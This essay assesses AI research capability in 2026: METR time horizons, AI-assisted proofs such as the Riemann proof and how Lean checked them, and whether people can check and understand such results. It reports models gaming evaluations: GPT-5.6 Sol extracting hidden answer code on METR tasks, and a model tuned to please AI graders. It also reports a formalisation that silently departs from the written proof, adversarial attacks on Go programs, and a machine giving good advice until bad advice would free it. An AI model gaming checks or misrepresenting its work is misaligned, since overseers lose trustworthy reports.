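The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

In the spring of 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours, based on METR's chart. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, these two figures would imply that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

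| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 40 hours | 2 to 5 | 29% |

On the same curve, the chance of success would reach 99% only for tasks shorter than ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks in the set, a few faulty tasks or a different choice of curve can move the estimate by many hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results have become more sensitive to modelling choices as models approach the top of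 the scale. Correcting one statistical mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier models.

Cheating by models makes the measurements less reliable. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

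On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them longer and more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report put the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months.

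Even an accurate time horizon of a week would not show that a model exceeds the best humans. METR likens its tasks to work given to a new employee or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. Someone who has worked on the project for years may need far less time, and the best engineers can do things the contractor could not do at all.

Naam argues that METR's chart is misleading about real work. By his reading of company data, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from the chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Familiarity with the project might explain a tenfold gap, so a real difference between tests and daily work probably remains. But people misunderstand instructions too, and the company data don't show how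 often a human colleague would have succeeded with the same brief requests.

### Thirteen famous problems

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether machines exceed the best humans, because many able people have tried and failed to solve them. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's page of unsolved mathematics problems, with some help from Claude, to count the famous problems solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, mathematicians solved about three a year, none with any stated use of AI. In 2026, people had claimed solutions to 13 by the end of November, all with AI.

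If solutions still arrived at random at the old rate, a year with ten or more would occur about once in 900 years. But some of the 13 claimed solutions may turn out to be wrong. Wikipedia listed ten, and Pagel added three that it had not yet listed. Volunteers maintain the Wikipedia page, so a listing there doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

Independent mathematicians have checked the Riemann proof by computer, but other claims are much less secure. On 24 November OpenAI claimed an exact value for the matrix multiplication exponent, which measures how hard it is to multiply large tables of numbers. The next day the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra. Pagel published her count within a week of both announcements. The theory of gravity doesn't really belong in a count of solved mathematical problems, because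 even flawless mathematics would not show that it describes the world. Pagel also treats OpenAI's October disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems, as a claim. Even if half of the 13 fail, 2026 will have had about twice the usual number.

The tally leaves out the problems that models tried and failed to solve, and AI companies have an incentive to publicise their successes. It also counts work that people and machines did together. In Pagel's description, the mathematician frames the question and guides the work, while many agents try different strategies and some supervise the others. So the tally shows that people using AI can solve problems that people had not solved without it, but it doesn't show what the machines could do alone.

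A person may have proved the Riemann hypothesis first. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Claude's proof appeared. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft.

Few people expected such a year. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had given only a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Understanding AI reports that prediction markets also gave low odds for the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

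The Clay Institute waits two years before awarding a prize, so "solved" here has to mean a checked proof. One surprise proves little about the superforecasters, since events to which good forecasters give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the markets and a leading expert were wrong in the same direction. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that some other part of mathematics will stay beyond machines for decades, though a much weaker reason to expect equally fast progress in ecology.

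### Research that no program can mark

Some of METR's November tasks required judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

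The models are improving. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The reports may differ because a design could be of acceptable quality and still not be one that METR wanted to use. On either account, the models are well behind the best human designers.

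Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

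Two projects are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, so two typical papers by people would also both be rejected about 56% of the time. But the authors knew their subjects unusually well, and the agents' success at engineering suggests that the weakness was in the research itself. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the study is better evidence of what agents could do in the summer of 2026 than in December.

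OpenAI has data on far more tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, is the source of the finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A second *Research acceleration* report followed in November, with estimates of how often agents succeeded entirely on their own:

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
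|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but agents still could not finish most of the longer tasks alone. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. The September figures don't show whether the agents plan badly or researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

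In biology, the most prominent claim is in dispute. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group had already made the main observation, Claude's contribution was probably closer to an assistant's than to a discoverer's. A full record of what the researchers told the model, and when, would help settle the dispute. For now, the case is weak evidence that AI systems exceed the best biologists.

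### What happened to the superhuman Go programs

In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat the Go program KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had found its weakness by training a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but was generally weak enough to lose to human amateurs.

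The weakness proved difficult to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo that had been trained on positions from the known attack, put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a third program with a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attacking programs won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three, respectively. Most of the successful attacks were new forms of the original encircling attack.

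These results show that a known weakness can survive determined attempts to repair it, though they are about Go programs from 2024 and earlier and don't show that the frontier models of 2026 have similar gaps. A laboratory could find a model's blind spots by accident, without an attacking program to search for them. If it generated a million hypotheses and tested the ones its model rated highest, those would tend to include the ideas the model had badly overrated.

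### Are the successes confined to checkable fields?

Many of the best results are in fields where a program can check answers, which is also where reinforcement learning works best. One hypothesis is that the resulting ability hardly carries over to other work. A weaker version is that it does, but more slowly and less completely.

METR's judgement tasks and Kirgis and colleagues' two projects support at least the weaker form. So does Zvi's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one reviewer's impression, but training on automatic scores might be expected to produce that behaviour.

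Part of the pattern could come from how people measure AI. Naam points out that tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Even if models were equally good at both, most published successes would still be on clear-cut tasks, because those are easier to count.

TechRadar reports that between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. When writing code for the systems that run finished models, they succeeded 25% of the time. Code is usually easier to check by machine than a written summary, so under the strong form we would expect the opposite order. The communication tasks may have been easier, or a vague summary may be accepted where a faulty program would crash.

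The evidence favours the weaker form of the claim. AI's improvement at designing evaluations is hard to reconcile with the strong form. Its success at persuasion also counts against the strong form, though less clearly, because donations are easy to count.

A fair test would need to include choices that people can judge only later. Suppose a funding body collected 100 pairs of research proposals, each with one from a leading scientist and one from an AI system working alone. It would hide who wrote them, fund them all equally and ask independent experts five years later which proposal in each pair had taught them more. If the AI's proposal won at least 59 times, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that many wins less than 5% of the time if each side were equally likely to win. Such a result in a field like ecology, where no program could have scored the proposals,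 would count heavily against the strong form. Repeating it in several fields would make even the weaker form hard to defend.

### Verdicts by standard

| Standard | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better overall than each person taken singly | Met in some fields, not measurable for science as a whole |
| Better than the best person at every task | Met in some narrow fields, not shown for science |
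| Better than all of humanity working together | Not measurable at present |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Not shown |

AI systems probably meet the first standard on mathematics problems with definite answers, where no mathematician has Astra's range. Science also involves planning and judgement, and there is no agreement on how much weight to give them. AI systems meet the second standard in single tasks such as chess and protein structure prediction. Present evidence suggests they don't meet it across the whole of science, because they still do worse than people at some tasks that need judgement. These weaknesses are also evidence that they don't meet Bostrom's definition, but they are not conclusive, because "virtually all" allows for exceptions.

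Nobody has run Genewein and colleagues' comparison with tens of thousands of experts limited to the technology of 2010, and it would hardly be practical. The Riemann hypothesis is the closest thing to such a test. Mathematicians had failed to settle it in the 151 years up to 2010, though never with tens of thousands of them working on it, and a mathematician working with Claude proved it in 2026.

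## Checking results that no person could have found

Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, then confirmed a proof by Claude and Alpöge in about a day. This was possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

Factoring is a small example. Someone who looks for the factors of 1,022,117 by trying the primes in order will succeed on the 169th attempt, with 1,009, but checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about as much computing as one processor core could do in 2,700 years, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second. The person who does the multiplication needn't trust whoever found the factors or know how they did it.

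Many claims have no such short check. A salesman can confirm that a tour is shorter than 10,000 kilometres by adding up the distances, but that doesn't prove that no shorter tour exists. A machine can't show that White can force a win from a certain chess position just by listing the moves, because Black could reply in too many ways.

### How a weak checker can question a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, the checker asks a series of partly random questions that the prover can reliably answer only if the claim is true. Vlerick's colour-blind man, who relies on his wife to tell him which things are red, could test her this way. Suppose she says that two balls, which look the same to him, differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only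 guess, and her chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be 1/2^20, or about one in a million. So 20 correct answers would convince him that she sees a difference, but he still would not know whether she had exchanged the names "red" and "green".

The same approach works for calculations that are far too long for the checker. Suppose a prover claims to know the total of a formula's values over every combination of inputs, each 0 or 1. For the formula 2x + xy + 3y, the four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the true total is 11, but a dishonest prover claims 12.

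1. The checker asks for the total over y, as a formula in x. The true answer is 5x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The prover needs values that add up to 12, so it answers 6x + 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 45 (the true one gives 38), so the prover now has to defend 45.
3. With x fixed at 7, the checker asks for a formula in y. The true answer is 10y + 14. The prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 45, so it answers 11y + 17.
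4. The checker picks 4 for y, and the prover's formula gives 61. The checker then works out the original formula for x = 7 and y = 4, gets 54 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover can get away with a false claim in a given round only if the checker happens to pick the crossing point. With two inputs, the checker could have added up the four values itself. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30 combinations, but for a formula of this kind the checker still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of its own. If it picks each number from a billion possibilities, it accepts a false total with a probability of at most one in ten million.

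In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that such questioning can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. (A "reasonable" amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

Shamir's theorem doesn't assume that the prover is honest, which makes it attractive for checking claims by machines that people don't trust. But it does assume that the prover can't predict the checker's random choices, that the checker makes no mistakes in its own small calculation, and that the claim is a precise mathematical one. Answering all the checker's questions can also take an enormous amount of computing power, so a real machine might be right about a chess position and still be unable to complete the proof.

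### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and his formula gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x above 2,657 is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), or about 550 for a million. For x = 10^24, the estimate would be right to within about one part in eight billion.

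Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

He extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the ripple grows. A real part of 1/2 limits the growth to about √x.

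### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge's four-page note gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. The proof is based on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics by counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for example, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, even when each is counted as many times as its multiplicity, so if every solution has multiplicity 10, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

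The blog thezvi reproduces much of the note. Alpöge wrote that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. There they replaced multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", transformations between families of highly symmetrical functions. Claude suggested making the chain about √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X.

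Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, credits Claude with the idea. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude only with its length. The note says the earlier ideas "led us" to it, which fits either account.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on his description of events.

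### Seventeen million lines, and then 76,000

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code but no paper. The files contain about 17 million lines and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and Maier notes that they have no comments. Someone who read one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 12 years to read them all.

He also said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and many news outlets repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke. He apologised for the confusion and admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The page count therefore doesn't indicate how long a readable proof would be.

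The line count was misleading too. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions that they had made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. The other has about 76,000, more than 200 times shorter than the original. The same reader could read it in about 13 working days, but might not follow the argument.

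### Buzzard's four questions

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the original proof on 21 November. (Mathlib is a library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean.) Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that their checks correspond to four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Buzzard meant the questions for any formal proof made by AI.

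1. **Does the formal statement match the informal one?** A slip in a definition could turn a famous problem into a trivial one. Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib, and which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. It takes up one line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. People read the definitions behind this line by hand. Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly wrong definition would probably have broken that connection.

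2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also rebuilt it on a system isolated from the network and from the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same output. This guards against files that interfere with the computer checking them.

3. **Does it prove that exact statement?** Lean code can contain a placeholder, "sorry", that makes Lean accept an unproved step. It can also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or quietly redefine a term. Volunteers searched the files and found no placeholders or new axioms. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two comparison tools confirmed that they match Mathlib's statements.

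4. **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Lean's own kernel accepted every file, and so did four checkers that programmers had written independently. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, as Mint (2026) reports.

One of the independent checkers, nanoda, finished checking the proof in 28 minutes using 80 processor threads, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Finding the proof took about six weeks, roughly 2,000 times as long, and probably far more computing power.

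If each of the five checkers had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of accepting an invalid proof, the chance of all five accepting it would be one in 10^15. The checkers are not fully independent, because a flaw in the logical rules they share would affect all of them. Still, Sutherland's estimate that the chance of anything "fishy" is "approximately zero" seems fair.

The communities announced their "full confidence" shortly before all the checks were complete. On the morning of 22 November, the official comparison tool was still checking the main proof, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. Xataka later answered yes to all four questions. On 26 November, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version, and his tools found no errors. Both versions also prove a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions,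 the Dirichlet L-functions.

The Clay Institute has not yet recognised the solution. It requires publication, general acceptance and a two-year wait, so even if a journal published a full account in January 2027, the institute could not consider a prize before January 2029. The wait matters much less for a proof that five programs have checked step by step. The institute's rules don't mention AI, according to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, and its president has said the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can receive the money.

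### A Lean proof that did not match the written one

A formal proof can be correct even when the written proof it was meant to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write this argument in Lean. At x = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The model returned Lean code that uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, but that does not make the written proof correct.

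The usual procedure makes it likely that the Lean proof will differ from the written one. A model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel has no access to the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the model can get its code accepted only by departing from that proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The paper argues that a fluid's motion can break down in finite time. One of its lemmas limits how sharply a certain function can vary. To control a given number of that function's derivatives, the lemma requires information about four more derivatives of a second function. The corresponding Lean result requires five more, so it is weaker. The two versions also differ in their bound on a pressure term and in the argument for it.

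They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem. The mismatch matters to anyone who uses the paper's intermediate results. A mathematician who used the four-derivative lemma in another problem, for example, would be relying on a step Lean has not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general even harder than the halting problem, because working out what an ambiguous phrase means can require solving arbitrarily difficult mathematics. This result concerns the worst case, and careful authors can avoid most ambiguities by defining their terms. People still have to compare the two versions, which is difficult in practice. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to point out each of the two discrepancies, but Bastounis and colleagues describe checking them by hand as "highly time consuming".

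Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoids the problem because there was no written proof to mistranslate. But a written account of the proof may still misstate the code, which is all that Lean has checked. Rubinstein is writing such an account with help from several AI models, and the November draft runs to 265 pages.

According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, there is also a dispute over whether OpenAI's theorem answers the original Navier–Stokes question, although the code has passed checkers that members of the Lean community built themselves. The dispute is about the first of Buzzard's questions, which a kernel cannot check.

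### Masullo's 940-page draft

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a year earlier than planned. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. According to Datta, Masullo calls the draft incomplete. It now seems much less likely that a person proved the hypothesis first.

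The reported problems may not be real, since AI models sometimes flag errors that aren't there. But a specialist can examine a suspected gap on one page much faster than she could find it in 940 pages. Checking is again easier than finding, and here that helps people check human work.

Specialists can disagree for years about a written proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were "99%" certain it was correct. Hales then launched a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a 500-page proof of the abc conjecture. Two mathematicians identified what one of them called a "serious, unfixable gap", and Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand his work (Quanta Magazine, *Why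 Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, 2023). A complete formal proof would settle the argument in his favour, but without one, other mathematicians have to decide whose judgement to trust.

### Sciences without a proof checker

A laboratory can check a claim about a protein by measuring the protein, though a kernel cannot check it. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest in protein structure prediction, gave the entrants about 100 amino acid sequences whose structures laboratories had determined, or were about to determine, but had not published. The test was fair because the entrants couldn't look up the answers. AlphaFold's typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was nearly three times as large.

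DeepMind has released more than 200 million predicted protein structures, but laboratories have measured only a few hundred thousand. Biologists therefore have to judge most of the predictions by how accurate the tested ones were. If they measured 300 predicted structures chosen at random and found no serious errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the predictions were seriously wrong, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. They still would not know which predictions were wrong. The proteins they have measured so far are also not a random sample, because some kinds are much easier to study in a laboratory. Mathematicians don't have to rely on samples when a proof is written in Lean, because Lean checks every step.

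Other predictions, such as a drug's effect on deaths over five years, take far longer to check than to make.

The candidate quantum theory of gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted on 25 November is harder still to check. Physicists would first have to establish that its mathematics is consistent, and a proof assistant might help with that. They would then have to show that the theory agrees with general relativity and quantum mechanics wherever experiments have confirmed those theories. Even a theory that passed both tests might be wrong, because several theories could pass them. To choose between them, physicists need a prediction on which the theories differ. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong at energies almost a million billion times higher than those of the largest particle collider, so a decisive experiment may be impossible unless the theory predicts a faint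 effect at lower energies. Physicists could hardly have completed this work within weeks, so the theory is best treated as an unverified proposal.

### Seven hundred results at once

According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts in October. If specialists could check 50 a year, they would need more than 14 years to check them all. If OpenAI released another 700 every year, the backlog would grow by 650 a year.

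If every result had a formal proof that took as long to check as the Riemann proof, one machine could check all 700 in about two weeks. People would still have to read the statements, which at two hours each would take 1,400 hours, less than a year's work for one person. But in mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of these results.

Writing formal proofs used to be too slow to help. Formalising a one-page textbook proof could take several days or even weeks, according to the mathematician Floris van Doorn in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude formalised the whole proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Wiles's original paper has 129 pages, and the Lean version has 13 million lines. The ratio of the two lengths, called the de Bruijn factor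 (Computational Complexity, 2026), is about 2,500, assuming 40 lines a page. The ratio is so high largely because Wiles could cite earlier results that Claude had to prove.

Faster formalisation makes the definitions a bigger concern. The Riemann proof was unusually easy to check in this respect because people had already written a one-line statement of the problem. New research often needs new definitions, and machines have begun to write those too. The start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into 16 million lines of Lean. If a definition is subtly wrong, theorems that use it may be valid in Lean but not mean what mathematicians think they mean. People would have to read the definitions to find such errors, and a large library contains thousands of them.

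In most sciences, the only machine that could check a paper is another AI model, which, unlike a kernel, can accept wrong results. Suppose machines submit 1,010 papers, of which ten are right. A reviewer that accepts every correct paper and only 1% of the wrong ones would accept ten correct papers and ten wrong ones, so half the accepted papers would be wrong. The more papers machines produce for each good one, the lower the reviewer's error rate has to be. A second reviewer would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but very little if both were copies of the same model.

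### What people can still check

Claim 2 includes the prediction that people would no longer be able to check new knowledge. So far this is false for mathematics with formal proofs, even when no person could have found the proof. In other fields, whether people can check a result depends largely on the kind of claim.

| Claim | How people can check it | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| These are the factors of a number | Multiply them | Their own arithmetic |
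| A theorem with a formal proof | Run several kernels and read the statement | The logical rules, the software and the experts who read the definitions |
| A theorem with only a written proof | Ask specialists to read it | The specialists' skill and patience |
| A prediction that a laboratory can test | Measure a random sample | The instruments and the choice of sample |
| A theory that no feasible experiment can test | Look for contradictions and compare it with established theories | The judgement of a few specialists |
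| Advice about which research to pursue | Follow it and see what happens | The adviser's record |

Good hoped an ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to keep it under control. Most of that advice belongs in the last row. People could check some parts more strictly. For example, a proof assistant could confirm that control software meets its specification, but not that the specification is adequate. For the rest, they would have to rely on the machine's record, which would be weak evidence if the machine had a reason to give good advice until bad advice would free it.

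## Understanding results that no person found

People can confirm a theorem with a proof assistant without knowing why it is true. Scientific understanding requires an explanation that they can apply to new cases. People can mistake knowledge, accurate prediction or a feeling of insight for understanding until someone asks them about a new case.

The first *n* odd numbers, for example, always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Four people might believe this on different grounds:

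- Anna read it in a reliable textbook, so she knows that it is true.
- Ben tried the first thousand cases on a computer, so he can predict the next one with confidence.
- Clara pictures a square of dots. Wrapping an L-shaped layer around a single dot takes three more dots, the next layer takes five and the next seven, and each layer completes a bigger square. She understands the result.
- David once nodded along to Clara's explanation. He feels that he understands the result, but he can't reconstruct the argument.

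All four would answer a question about squares correctly. If asked which numbers add up to cubes in the same way, Clara can wrap layers around a small cube and work out that the cube and its layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 pieces. The other three would have to start from nothing, and David would be surprised.

### Answers and solutions

Four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that the company had not solved the problem. They distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid deductions, which a machine can check without understanding the argument. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to one another and reuse. The two used to occur together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated deduction without first having some of the ideas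 behind it. AI systems can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede call such a proof an "answer" and reserve "solution" for one that is both valid and intelligible.

They hold people to the same standard. William Thurston had a major insight into three-dimensional shapes but published incomplete proofs of it. In 1993, two critics complained that such work could become a roadblock for other mathematicians.

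The Riemann hypothesis fits their account well. Few mathematicians doubted it, so learning that it is true changed few minds. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard said, according to the Hindustan Times. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), he had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University agreed that the paper didn't yet teach people much, but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

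For other purposes an answer is enough. The many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone can follow its proof. Someone who needs the factors of a large number has solved her problem once she has them. Intelligibility also depends on the reader and can change over time. If specialists work out the ideas behind the Navier–Stokes proof in 2028, the answer will have become a solution even though OpenAI's files are the same. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that mathematicians use proofs to convince, to reconstruct and to formalise, among other things, and have no single fixed standard for them. De Toffoli and Duede's distinction is sound, but their use of "solution" is too strict. "Proved but not yet understood" describes the same situation more clearly.

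### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have been in this position before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, with no two neighbouring countries the same colour. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them.
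3. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole map.
4. The smaller map does have a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

Many mathematicians disliked the proof because no person could check all the cases by hand. A reader of these four steps can see why the computer's work is enough to prove the theorem, but not why every arrangement passes the test, so mathematicians had a reason to return to the problem. In September 2026, fifty years after the computer proof, Quanta Magazine reported that a rare new proof had brought important insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that represent such maps.

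### When no person has the explanation

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists already rely on work they cannot check. A doctor who prescribes a drug relies on a statistician's analysis of the trial, and the statistician relies on a chemist's account of what was in the pills. But each could ask the next for an explanation and would probably get one.

After 20 November nobody, not even Levent Alpöge, could do that for the whole Riemann proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

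A result is harder to use when nobody can explain it. Suppose an engineer wants to use a theorem, but one of its assumptions is slightly false in her case. A specialist who understands the proof can tell her what the assumption is for and whether a small violation matters. If nobody understands the proof, she has to ask a machine for a new one and have it checked, and repeat this for every variation.

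Another philosopher, Paul Humphreys, described a science whose methods exceed human abilities. In one sense this happened long ago, since nobody could do the arithmetic behind a weather forecast by hand. A meteorologist can still explain what each part of the calculation is for, so the computer surpasses her only in speed. The first Riemann proof had 17 million uncommented lines, and people could not explain what most of its parts were for.

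### The unit distance counterexample

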